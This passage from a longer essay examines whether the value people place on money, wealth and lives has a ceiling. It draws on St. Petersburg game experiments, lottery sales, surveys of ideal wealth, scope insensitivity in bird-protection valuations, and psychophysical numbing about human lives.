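Real choices are too erratic for this to work exactly, so Demuynck and Hjertstrand allowed for people misjudging prices or probabilities. The results depend on how much error they tolerated in exchange for a narrower band. When they gave most weight to small errors, the upper limit on relative risk aversion had a median of 1.18 and the lower limit was zero for at least three quarters of people, so a typical person could be on either side of the threshold of 1. When they gave equal weight to small errors and a narrow band, the upper limit was below 1 for at least three quarters of people. When they gave most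 weight to a narrow band, it shrank almost to a single number for each person, with a median of 0.32.

However, even with errors as small as possible, the method had to assume that people misjudged prices by about 21 per cent on average, which is a large error for a theory in which people choose carefully. The experiment also involved only modest winnings, so these values may not hold for large sums.

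## How do people treat fortunes far beyond anything they will own?

To study fortunes larger than game-show prizes, researchers have used a coin game whose prizes have no upper limit, lottery ticket sales, and surveys about how much money people would want if they could have any amount.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, and $2ⁿ on toss n. The chance of winning $2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout. The number of tosses has no limit, so the average payout is infinite, but hardly anyone would give up their savings to play.

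Cramer tried to explain this reluctance with a ceiling of 10 or 20 million coins, and also with a square root. Bernoulli used a logarithm. The table shows the game's value under each proposal, ignoring the player's other wealth.

| How the player values winnings | Worth of the game |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the dollars, without limit | infinite |
| In proportion to the dollars up to $16.8 million (2²⁴), with no gain beyond | $25 |
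| By their square root | $5.83 |
| By their logarithm | $4 |

All three proposals give a modest price, and the two without a ceiling give the lowest prices, so a low bid is not evidence of a ceiling.

The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that if the prizes grow fast enough, the problem returns for the logarithm and any other utility function without a ceiling, so only a ceiling rules out every such game. For example, if utility is the natural logarithm of the winnings and the prize on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, the utility of that prize is 2ⁿ. Each toss again adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

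However, nobody could pay the larger prizes. The first five are about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. If the bank never paid more than the fifth prize, someone with logarithmic utility would value the game at only about $400.

The original game has the same weakness. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, calculate that if the bank can pay at most about $33 million, the average payout is only $26. Doubling the bank's funds adds $1. A bid of $20 could therefore reflect either a limit on what the bank can pay or Cramer's limit on what the player can enjoy, because both lower the value of the game in the same way.

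According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson object that the average remains infinite if the player thinks there is any chance, however small, that the bank can pay every prize. This is correct, but players may think there is no chance. Experimenters can avoid the issue by limiting the number of tosses.

### What people bid

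Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, collected real bids from 20 students for a St. Petersburg game with half the usual prizes, starting at $1. A week before the bidding, they gave each student $5 or $10 so that it would feel like the student's own money. After the student bid, they drew a random price, and the student paid that price to play if the bid was higher. The median bid was $1.75. Among 220 people who made hypothetical bids, the median was $1.50, although one person offered $50,000.

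They also asked about games that stopped after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses. The shortest had a top prize of $8 and an average payout of $2.50, and the longest had a top prize of $32,768 and an average payout of $8.50. People bid $1.50 or $2 for each game. Bids hardly changed when the game no longer offered a fortune, so a limit on the value of fortunes can't be the reason bids were low.

Hayden and Platt think people bid roughly the median payout. Half of all games pay $1 and the rest pay $2 or more, so the median lies between $1 and $2 however many tosses the rules allow. Bids also rose in proportion when the researchers raised the first prize from 1 cent to $4. They took this as evidence against diminishing marginal utility, which should matter less when the stakes are smaller. But logarithmic utility of the winnings alone would also make bids proportional to the prizes. Under that utility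 function, the full game is worth $2 and the three-toss version $1.83, so these bids don't clearly distinguish it from the median rule.

People would bid much more than they do if they applied either a bounded or an unbounded utility function to their total wealth. Someone with $50,000 should pay about $8.80 for the full game if their utility is logarithmic, which is unbounded, and about $8.60 if it is the bounded function x/(1+x), where x is wealth as a multiple of present wealth. Because these amounts are so close, even a perfectly rational person's bid would be almost no evidence of whether their utility is bounded.

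Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt offered 30 people in Germany nine coin-toss games to play with their own money. The games allowed between one and nine tosses. Each paid €2 if heads came on the first toss, doubled the prize for each further toss it took, and paid nothing if heads never came. Each cost 25 cents less than its average payout. The researchers picked one of each person's nine decisions at random and carried it out. The one-toss game cost €0.75, and 87 per cent accepted it. Only 17 per cent accepted the nine-toss game, which cost €8.75 and had a top prize of €512.

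The researchers concluded that people don't simply maximise their average winnings. Diminishing marginal utility of total wealth poorly explains refusals over such small sums, because anyone with more than about €2,000 should have accepted all nine games, whether their utility was logarithmic or followed x/(1+x).

*The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, a later study by Cox, Kroll and colleagues, reversed the payments. Fifteen students could accept n euros to play a game of up to n tosses in which they would owe €2 for heads on the first toss, €4 on the second, and so on. The refusal rate was 40 per cent for one toss, 47 per cent for two and 67 per cent for three, and tended to keep rising. If people ignored small chances, they should have become keener on the longer games, because they would have ignored the largest losses.

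The study also replaced money with waiting time. One group's choices showed that they liked gambling over how long they would wait, yet other students turned down St. Petersburg games with waiting times as the stakes. Cox and colleagues conclude that neither diminishing marginal utility nor neglect of small chances explains the paradox. The money experiment alone would not establish this, because it was tiny and because someone whose losses hurt more and more as they grow would also refuse these games. But the most anyone could gain in that experiment was €9, so a ceiling on the value of riches did not cause the refusals.

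### Trouble with a ceiling and without one

In *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, Cox and Sadiraj (2008) argue that theories of risky choice have absurd implications whether or not utility has a ceiling. Menger's method produces a game for which a person whose utility has no ceiling should give up any sum, while a person whose utility has one must prefer some finite sum to an even chance of unlimited money.

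To see why, suppose utility cannot exceed A, and a coin toss gives a person either z dollars or an unlimited fortune. The toss is worth at most

½·A + ½·u(z).

This is less than A, so some finite sum is worth more. With one bounded function of a type researchers often fit to laboratory choices, the person would rather have $77 for certain than an even chance of unlimited money or nothing.

Many alternatives to expected utility let people overweight or underweight probabilities, but this does not remove the problem. Suppose a person gives the outcome of toss n a weight hₙ instead of 1/2ⁿ. As long as hₙ is above zero, a prize with a utility of at least 1/hₙ adds at least 1 to the game's value, so an endless series of such prizes again makes that value infinite. If utility has a ceiling A and the person gives an even chance a weight of g, the toss is worth at most g·A + (1 − g)·u(z), which is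 still below A.

Reweighting can even make the second problem worse. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people give a 50 per cent chance of a gain a weight of 0.42. With that weight, the $77 in the example falls to about $55. Cox and Sadiraj also describe a model that reweights probabilities and was fitted to choices people made in the laboratory. It implies that people would take 40 cents for certain over a 50 per cent chance of $77.

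These examples are good evidence against very low ceilings, but not against ceilings in general. If someone with $200,000 were offered a coin toss that would either leave them with that amount or give them unlimited wealth, isoelastic utility with an η of 1.61 implies that they would accept about $620,000 for certain instead. With an η of 1.18, they would need about $9.4 million. Plenty of sensible people might choose $9.4 million over a coin toss for everything. The absurd case of a game worth any price depends on prizes that nobody could pay. The dilemma shows that no utility function gives comfortable answers at every scale, but a high enough ceiling causes little trouble for the amounts people encounter.

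### Lottery jackpots

Lotteries offer the largest prizes that ordinary people can really win. *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,035 draws of the American lotteries Mega Millions and Powerball between 2010 and 2020. If nobody wins the jackpot, it rolls over to the next draw. Because rollovers happen by chance, the researchers could separate the jackpot's effect on ticket sales from other influences.

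When the expected jackpot payout per ticket rose by 10 cents, sales rose by almost a fifth. A 10-cent rise corresponds to about $56 million more on the advertised jackpot, given odds of one in 300 million and allowing for shared prizes and delayed payment. The logarithm of sales rose in nearly a straight line with the expected payout and showed no sign of levelling off. The period studied included jackpots of more than $1.5 billion in 2016 and 2018, but such draws were rare, and the average jackpot was only about $69 million.

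Sales did not respond at all to Powerball's second prize, which in California also rolls over and varied between $183,000 and $7.7 million in 2014. If only the value of money mattered, and each extra dollar added less than the one before, an extra dollar of average payout should have attracted at least as many buyers through the second prize as through the jackpot. Something other than the value of the money must therefore be driving sales, so the response to the jackpot may not show that people still value extra money when they imagine already having tens of millions.

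Lockwood and colleagues' model shows what the sales can reveal. Let π be the chance of winning a prize w, Φ(π) the weight buyers give that chance, and m′(w) the value of an extra dollar to a winner compared with a dollar today. Then

(response to $1 more average payout) / (response to $1 off the price) = (Φ(π)/π) × m′(w).

For the jackpot, the left-hand side is about 1.7/0.5, or 3.4. It would be below 1 if buyers weighted chances correctly and valued extra money less as they got richer. Assuming a utility curve, the researchers estimated that buyers give the jackpot 230 times the weight its probability warrants.

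The probability weight we infer depends on the utility curve we assume. For a buyer with $1 million of lifetime wealth and a jackpot worth $100 million, a weight of 3.4 times the true probability is enough to produce the observed ratio if each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. With logarithmic utility, the weight must be about 340 times the probability, and with an η of 2, which implies a ceiling on utility, about 35,000 times. We can infer from sales only the product of the weight and the value of the extra money, so a bounded curve fits if buyers exaggerate their chances enough.

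The weight need not be a mistake, either. A ticket lets someone spend a few days imagining life as a billionaire, which may be more fun than imagining life with $40 million, even if the extra money would make no difference to them. Lockwood and colleagues surveyed Americans about their lottery spending, their enjoyment of the lottery and their grasp of probability. They attributed about 30 per cent of the excess weight to errors and poor self-control, leaving the rest to motives such as anticipation and entertainment, but they warn that their survey does not establish causation. Large jackpots also get more publicity, while players have to work out the next second prize for themselves. High sales for a billion-dollar jackpot are therefore weak evidence of what a billion dollars is worth to a winner.

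### How much money would be enough?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants chose among imaginary lotteries with prizes rising in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. All had the same odds, and winning required no work or sacrifice.

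In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8 and 39 per cent of people in each country chose $100 billion, which the researchers interpreted as wanting as much as possible. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power and success.

If the answers are sincere, they imply more than bounded utility. Someone with a bounded utility function such as x/(1+x) still gains a little from every extra dollar, so at equal odds they should choose $100 billion. Choosing $10 million makes sense only if the rest of the money would add nothing or do harm. Great wealth may well do harm, by attracting fraudsters or spoiling friendships, but a winner could give most of it away.

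The question, however, was about an ideal life, and people lost nothing by giving a modest answer. Because the odds were equal, we also can't tell how much of their chance of winning people would give up for a larger prize. Suppose instead that they had to choose between a 50 per cent chance of $10 million and a 49 per cent chance of $100 million. A person who had no use for more than $10 million would take the 50 per cent chance, while someone with $200,000 and logarithmic utility would easily prefer the 49 per cent chance of $100 million.

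Some people may not have thought of uses for a larger fortune. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less, which is at most $25,000 a year over 40 years. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) reports that people who chose $100 billion were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, even though they did not rank helping others any higher among their values. They may have chosen the largest prize because they had already thought of helping others, or they may have thought of it only when they had to explain what they would do with the money.

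Surveys of what people say they lack have a different limitation, which is that they ask only about the goods on a list. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) re-analysed the full data on 11,865 people from American surveys conducted from 1975 to 1991. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. Easterlin had used the same surveys to argue that wants grow as fast as incomes, so that people always want about two more things than they have. But the surveys listed only ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, so someone who owned all ten could still want things the surveys didn't ask about.

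The same surveys also included broader questions, which avoid the problem of the short list. Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, and that this share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. But a desire that changes so much in two decades is unlikely to reflect a fixed limit in human nature.

### Ideal happiness, lifespan and intelligence

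People also set limits on other good things. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked thousands of people in two studies, covering 9 and 27 nations, to choose their ideal levels of several qualities. On scales from 0 to 100, people typically placed their ideal happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose maximum happiness, which the researchers described as "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone could reasonably reject that because they would want to grieve for a friend.

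The questions about lifespan and intelligence had no top score, so, as Hornsey and colleagues rightly note, a reluctance to mark the end of a scale cannot explain the answers. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, or 120 if a pill guaranteed eternal youth. Even with the pill, only 29 per cent of people in the first study wanted to live forever. The average ideal IQ was about 123. But people may have chosen these figures by starting from what is normal and adding a little. The IQ question came with a diagram that labelled 130 as above average and 160 as exceptionally gifted.

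The lifespan answers were also unstable. With eternal youth, the median in Peru rose from 150 years in the first study to 500 in the second, while in China it fell from about 200 to 120. A healthy, youthful person who had named 120 would probably not be content to die at that age, so the survey answers don't show that people would turn down another year. The researchers also asked about ideal income, but discarded the answers because some people seemed to have given weekly or monthly figures.

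Modesty probably also plays a part. People in countries with strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist traditions chose lower ideals for themselves than people elsewhere did, but about the same ideals for society. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that in these cultures, wanting the most for oneself can seem immature or arrogant. If so, some people who name a moderate ideal may be saying how much they think one person should want, and they might still want far more for everyone else.

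## Why do people pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000?

Most of the evidence on how much people value the lives of others comes from surveys, because the lives of wild animals and distant strangers have no market price. Economists describe an imaginary programme and ask people what they would pay for it, a method known as contingent valuation.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil. Exxon expected officials to use contingent valuation to price the damage, so it hired researchers at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method. One of their experiments, which produced the method's most famous result, tested whether people would pay more to save more birds. William Desvousges, who led the work, expected the method to pass easily.

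### The bird study

For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls. The shoppers read that ducks and geese drown when they land on ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico. The government was considering making owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost. After a reminder to think about their income and expenses, the shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. Atlanta is far from the Central Flyway, the birds' migration route, so few of the shoppers would ever hunt or watch them.

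The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the netting would save.

| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds | Share as the questionnaire described it | Mean bid | Median bid | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02% | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | 0.24% | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
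| 200,000 | 2.4% | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

These figures leave out 29 per cent of the answers. Most of the people excluded gave no number or bid zero in protest, for example because they thought their household should not have to pay. The researchers also removed some extremely high bids.

The mean bid was $8 higher for the largest programme than for the smallest, with a standard error of about $15. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of $21 to a rise of $37, so the study was too small to rule out a rise of almost half. But if people had valued each bird equally, the mean bid for the largest programme would have been about $8,000, which the data rule out.

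A companion experiment on oil spills had a similar result. One group valued a programme to limit the damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons, and another valued a programme that also covered larger spills. The mean bid was $144 for the smaller programme and $95 for the larger one.

### What separate groups can show

People who see all three numbers may bid more for the larger ones just to look consistent. Asking a separate group about each number removes this pressure, but it also removes the comparison that would help people judge whether 2,000 birds is a lot.

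Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 reprint that a survey asking separate groups about different quantities is harder for people than a market, where shoppers usually see the alternatives next to each other. He cited a study by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which people responded more to quantity when they chose between options with different amounts.

This matters for whether there is a ceiling. A person who truly gains nothing from saving more than 2,000 birds should be just as indifferent when the two numbers appear together. If the comparison makes them care, their flat bids did not reflect a limit on their concern. (Choices between programmes that save different numbers of people allow a similar comparison.)

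### Does the bid rise, and does it rise enough?

When bids don't respond to quantity, researchers call it scope insensitivity. A survey passes a weak scope test if people pay significantly more for more of the good, while a strong test also requires the increase to be large enough. In 1993, Kenneth Arrow and other experts on a panel advising the US government cited the bird study and decided that such surveys should have to pass a scope test in which separate groups bid on different quantities.

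The economist Richard Carson, a leading defender of contingent valuation, replied that well-run surveys usually pass the weak test. On this view, people need to understand what they are valuing, believe that the programme could deliver it, and answer with some care. People filled in the bird questionnaire by themselves in a shopping mall, which took 10 to 12 minutes. Still, the researchers had prepared it carefully, testing earlier versions on 199 people and revising the wording several times.

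One study that supports Carson used in-person interviews with about 2,500 people to estimate what they would pay to prevent damage from a proposed mine beside Kakadu National Park in Australia. According to Desvousges and colleagues, the median person would pay $53 to $80 a year to prevent minor damage and $124 to $143 to prevent major damage. People clearly responded to the size of the harm, but nobody can say whether they responded enough, because the survey did not quantify how much worse the major damage was.

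Even when there is a number, a strong test needs a standard for how fast bids should rise. Proportionality is the wrong standard for birds, since a person may reasonably care less about the 200,000th bird than about the first. In 2012, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train argued that a statistically significant rise is not enough to show an adequate response. They were right, and their point applies to Carson's defence. With large enough groups, a rise from $80 to $88 would be statistically significant and pass the weak test, even though it would imply almost the same values as no rise.

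### Buying moral satisfaction

The best-known explanation for flat bids comes from Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*. They asked some people what they would pay for a programme to improve disaster preparation, and others what they would pay for only the rescue equipment and personnel, one part of that programme. The two groups bid about the same. But people who had just valued the whole programme offered much less for the equipment and personnel.

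Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. A donor can get most of this feeling from helping birds at all, however many the money saves. As evidence, Kahneman and Knetsch found that people tended to offer more money for causes that were rated as more satisfying to support.

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, called this kind of account the contribution model. They contrasted it with the purchase model, in which people pay for a certain quantity of a good, as they would in a shop. If the contribution model is right, a plateau in bids shows only that the donor's good feeling has a limit.

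However, Bishop (2018) points out that the same effects occur with private goods that people buy with real money. People don't get moral satisfaction from buying things for themselves, so moral satisfaction cannot be the whole explanation. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally did not fit an explanation based on good feelings either.

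### What a flat bid implies

Let y be a person's income, P the most they would pay, u(y) the utility of income and v(n) the value they place on saving n birds. If they answer as the purchase model assumes, then at the highest acceptable payment the loss of money exactly cancels the gain:

u(y) − u(y − P) = v(n).

If u and y are the same in both cases and each extra dollar has some value, a person who would pay $80 to save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds must value saving them equally in both cases.

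People cannot pay more than they have, so their bids must level off eventually even if v(n) rises forever. But most households in the bird study were far from this limit. Suppose a household with an income of $35,000 has logarithmic utility of income and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds. If it valued saving 200,000 birds a hundred times as much, it should pay about $7,160. This is less than $8,000 because each dollar matters more to the household as it has fewer left, but that effect is too small to explain why the mean bid for 200,000 birds was only $88.

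The limit matters much more if people see the payment as coming from a small fund for good causes. The table treats the mean bids as one household's and shows what that household would pay under different assumptions, each chosen to give $80 for 2,000 birds. Utility is logarithmic in income, except in the fourth row, where it is logarithmic in the size of the fund.

| Assumption | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
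|---|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to n, paid from $35,000 | $80 | $792 | $7,160 |
| Value proportional to the logarithm of n, paid from $35,000 | $80 | $104 | $128 |
| Value proportional to n/(n + 200), paid from $35,000 | $80 | $87 | $88 |
| Value proportional to n, paid from a fund of $90 | $80 | $90 | $90 |
| Actual mean bids | $80 | $78 | $88 |

The third and fourth rows both fit the bids well, so we can't tell from the bids alone which is right. In the third, value has a ceiling, and the household is halfway to it after saving 200 of the flyway's 8.5 million birds. In the fourth, value has no ceiling, but the household spends almost all of its fund on the first 2,000 birds.

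### Testing the explanations

The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues ran an experiment in 1993 that helps to separate these two possibilities. They asked people what they would pay to prevent logging in protected wilderness areas. People bid little or no more for three areas than for one. Yet people who were told that one area was already safe bid as much for a second as others had bid for the first, and people who were told that two were safe bid as much for a third. If one area had been enough for people, they would probably have bid less for the second and third.

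This is strong evidence against a ceiling on the value of wilderness. If three areas were worth no more than one, adding a second to the first should have been worth almost nothing. The idea that people have a fund for good causes explains the result better. Protecting the first area had cost these people nothing, so they still had the whole fund to spend on the second.

Baron and Greene also tested the fixed-fund explanation by looking for budget limits on particular kinds of goods, and their results generally did not support it. In the bird study, moving up one income bracket raised the estimated bid by only about $3, which was not statistically different from zero. A typical bracket is about a third higher than the one below, so bids in proportion to income would have risen by roughly $20. If people did have a fund, its size depended little on their income.

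People may instead give a customary amount, such as their usual donation. The most common bid was $100 in two of the bird groups and zero in the third, and we would expect round sums if people answered from habit. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* tests this idea with six ways of asking people to pay for a better environment. A psychological model of altruism explained their answers except when the payment was a tax, so how people think about a payment depends partly on what the survey calls it. The bird study asked about higher prices, which are neither a donation nor a tax. Baron and Greene generally found no support in their experiments for the idea that people treat the question as a request for a contribution.

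People may also have been estimating a fair share of the cost. Desvousges and colleagues noticed many people doing this in early interviews, and added a sentence to the questionnaire stressing that they wanted to know the value of protecting the birds. But all three versions described the same rule for the same 250,000 or more ponds, so anyone who still answered with a share of the cost should have given the same amount whatever the number of birds. The questionnaire asked people for their reasons, and the options included the cost of the netting and their usual donation, but the researchers did not use these answers to screen bids above zero.

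People may also doubt that a programme will deliver what it promises. If they expect netting to save about 2,000 birds whatever the questionnaire claims, their bids will be flat even if they value every bird equally. In the bird study, researchers asked people whether they agreed that covering the ponds would not significantly affect the number of birds in the flyway. Those who agreed did not bid significantly less than the others in any of the three groups. This test is weak because saving 2,000 birds out of 8.5 million would make little difference to the population, so even people who fully trusted the netting could agree. The researchers had also excluded people whose reason for bidding zero was that they thought the netting would not work.

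Baron and Greene favour the explanation that people respond mainly to the kind of good and give little weight to its quantity. The bird study offers some support. People who agreed that any death of a migratory bird is a serious problem bid an estimated $39 to $62 more than others with similar characteristics. So a person's attitude to bird deaths in general affected bids much more than a hundredfold change in the number of deaths.

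If people were responding to the category, that would also explain why they bid so much for the smallest number of birds. The United States had about 93 million households at the time. If each had paid $80 a year, the total would have been $7.5 billion, or about $3.7 million for each of the 2,000 birds. For 200,000 birds, the mean bid of $88 implies about $41,000 each. People are unlikely to have decided, after careful thought, that a duck is worth $3.7 million. The bids may be so similar because people offered too much for 2,000 birds, as well as too little for 200,000.

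How much people offer for a good can depend heavily on what they have just considered. In 1993, Simon Kemp and Chris Maxwell asked some people about a broad range of public goods, then narrowed the question in steps to a single good. These people offered about 1/300 of what others offered when asked about that good alone. The payment equation assumes that v(n) exists before people hear the question, but a 300-fold difference suggests that many people make up their answer on the spot.

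### Paying to reduce one's own risk of death

We can't be sure how much more people should pay to save more birds. Economic theory does predict how payments should change for small changes in a person's own risk of dying. James Hammitt and John Graham explained in 1999 that payment should be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction in risk.

Let p be the chance of dying this year, θ a reduction in that chance, W the person's wealth and C the most they would pay. If being dead has a utility of zero, then

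(1 − p + θ)·u(W − C) = (1 − p)·u(W).

When the payment is small compared with wealth, this gives

C ≈ θ·u(W)/((1 − p)·u′(W)).

Everything on the right except θ stays the same, so doubling θ should double the payment. Someone who would pay $50 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000 should pay almost $100 for a reduction of 2 in 100,000. Even with wealth of only $50,000 and an η of 1.61, the declining value of money should lower the second payment to less than 20 cents below $100. Dividing $50 by 1/100,000 gives a value of a statistical life of $5 million. If the person would pay $50 for either reduction, the same calculation for the larger one gives only $2.5 million.

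People usually fail this test. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) reports that Henrik Lindhjem and colleagues reviewed 405 estimates of the value of a statistical life, and that fewer than a fifth showed even weak sensitivity to the size of the risk reduction.

A ceiling on utility cannot explain this insensitivity. Expected utility predicts near-proportional payment whether or not u is bounded, because only one life is at stake and equal small increases in the chance of survival have equal value. Moral satisfaction is not a natural explanation either when people are paying to protect themselves. Insensitivity can therefore arise without any limit on how much people value the outcome, so it is less convincing as evidence of a limit in the bird study.

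More likely, people cannot picture such small chances, or they dismiss them as too small to matter. (If the mind also compresses large numbers, something similar could happen with birds.) Researchers have tried visual displays of risk, which may help people understand the numbers. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues doubt that displays solve the basic problem, because the benefit of a tiny reduction in risk remains abstract, and people interpret it differently.

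They suggest asking about larger reductions. In one experiment they cite, people understood cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of around 1 in 1,000, and remembered them better three weeks later. The difference was greatest among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

When risk reductions are large, however, payment should no longer be proportional to the reduction. A person who has already paid a lot has less money left for further safety. Their starting risk matters too. In Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, a player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one. The risk of death falls by the same amount in both cases, but someone who will probably die anyway has less reason to save their money. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues worked out how to correct for both effects and recovered the right values from simulated answers. Real people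 may not answer as consistently as the simulation assumes.

Clearer comparisons may reduce this insensitivity without eliminating it. In *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions* (Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), people chose between options that reduced their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease by different amounts and at different costs. They were willing to pay more for larger reductions, but not proportionally more. The range of costs on offer should not alter how much a person wants to stay alive, but changing it shifted the average value of a statistical life by up to about 25 per cent and affected how sensitive people were to the size of the reduction.

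## How do people value large numbers of human lives?

Most people would agree that one stranger's life is worth as much as another's. If they applied this consistently, they would value saving 200 people twice as much as saving 100, and the value of saving lives would have no ceiling. But people will pay about the same to save a few birds as to save many, and about the same for small and large improvements in their own safety, which is a reason to doubt that anyone is so consistent. Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in choices about refugees, patients and sick children.

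### The same lives in a larger camp

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small developing country, choosing which programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a transport programme and a jobs programme, and the researchers scored their preferences from −6 to +6. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20, although most students knew that both saved the same number of people. When asked to compare the camps directly, 44 per cent said it was better to save people in the small camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent chose the large one.

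The effect was larger in a second study, in which 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent. (These figures leave out the 17 per cent of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

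In a third study, 165 students decided how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. For 65 per cent of them, the number rose with the number of people the disease killed. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 per cent gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. At these medians, the grant comes to $100,000 per life for the second group, and $100 per life for the first group when the disease killed 290,000.

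Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called the pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle that is obvious in a dark room is hardly noticeable in a bright one. They cite an experiment in which people's sense of how bad a war was rose with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with a hundred times as many deaths felt about 4.4 times as bad. When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, meaning the response was almost proportional.

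Like Cramer's square root, a power function of this kind has no ceiling. Nor does it imply that the first lives saved matter most. Suppose D(N) is how bad N deaths seem. The value of saving k of them is

D(N) − D(N − k).

If D is N to the power 0.32, saving 4,500 people is worth about ten times as much in the small camp as in the large one, which is an example of numbing. But within one camp, saving the first half of those at risk provides only 20 per cent of the value of saving everyone, and saving the rest provides the other 80 per cent. The students' ratings leaned slightly this way, averaging 5.73 for the plane where other aid already met much of the need for water and 5.27 where it met little. Numbing about deaths therefore makes each further rescue in a disaster more valuable than the last, the opposite of what we would expect if the value of lives saved had a ceiling.

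A different rule, valuing only the proportion of people saved, would put a ceiling on the value of saving lives, because rescuing everyone from a disaster would be worth the same whether it threatened a hundred people or a billion. Few people seem to follow this rule strictly. In the grant study, 10 per cent asked for a constant proportion.

The camp result has also replicated inconsistently. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The water-plane study replicated twice, but the study that paired each camp with other programmes failed to replicate three times. Each time it failed, people significantly preferred to save lives in the *larger* camp. Camp size affects people's answers, but the direction of the effect depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

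### Curves that flatten and curves that fall

Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, describes two ways people might reasonably value lives. They might count every life equally, so that total value rises in a straight line with the number of lives, or place extra value on the last members of a group facing extinction, so that the line curves upwards. Slovic thinks people's intuitive responses instead follow a curve that flattens, or one that rises and then falls.

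On the flattening curve, the first life matters a great deal and each further life adds less. Slovic suggests that the curve can level off within a handful of people, so that someone is no more concerned about six needy children than about five. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* likewise describes compassion as quickly approaching a horizontal limit, which would mean that feeling has a very low upper bound.

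The falling curve represents what psychologists call compassion fade, in which people do less for a group than for one person. Slovic describes an Israeli experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who asked some people to help eight children needing cancer treatment and others to help one of the eight. The treatment cost $300,000 in either case, but people gave much more for a single child than for the group.

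Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 41 such studies, with 13,259 participants. People were less willing to help larger groups of victims and gave them less help. They also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would achieve less. Group size had no significant effect on their empathic concern for the victims.

This makes the fade a poor guide to how much people value lives. If concern for the victims doesn't fall, a smaller gift may only reflect a donor's sense that $20 would make little difference. And $20 usually buys the same amount of help whether one child or a thousand need it, so even a donor who values every child equally has no reason to give more to a larger group. Kogut and Ritov's result is harder to explain this way, because the same $300,000 would have treated eight children instead of one.

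The falling curve much more plausibly describes how strongly an appeal moves people than which outcome they prefer. If it described their preferences, they would consider saving eight children worse than saving one, and would object if a doctor offered to treat the other seven for free.

Slovic also points to history, such as the world's failure to stop the Rwandan genocide, in which about 800,000 people died in 100 days. But governments had other reasons not to intervene, and Slovic himself gives a large role to security concerns that took priority over saving the victims. Large numbers can influence how much people donate after natural disasters, although not always the relevant numbers. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that the amount donated depended on how many people had died but not on how many survivors needed help.

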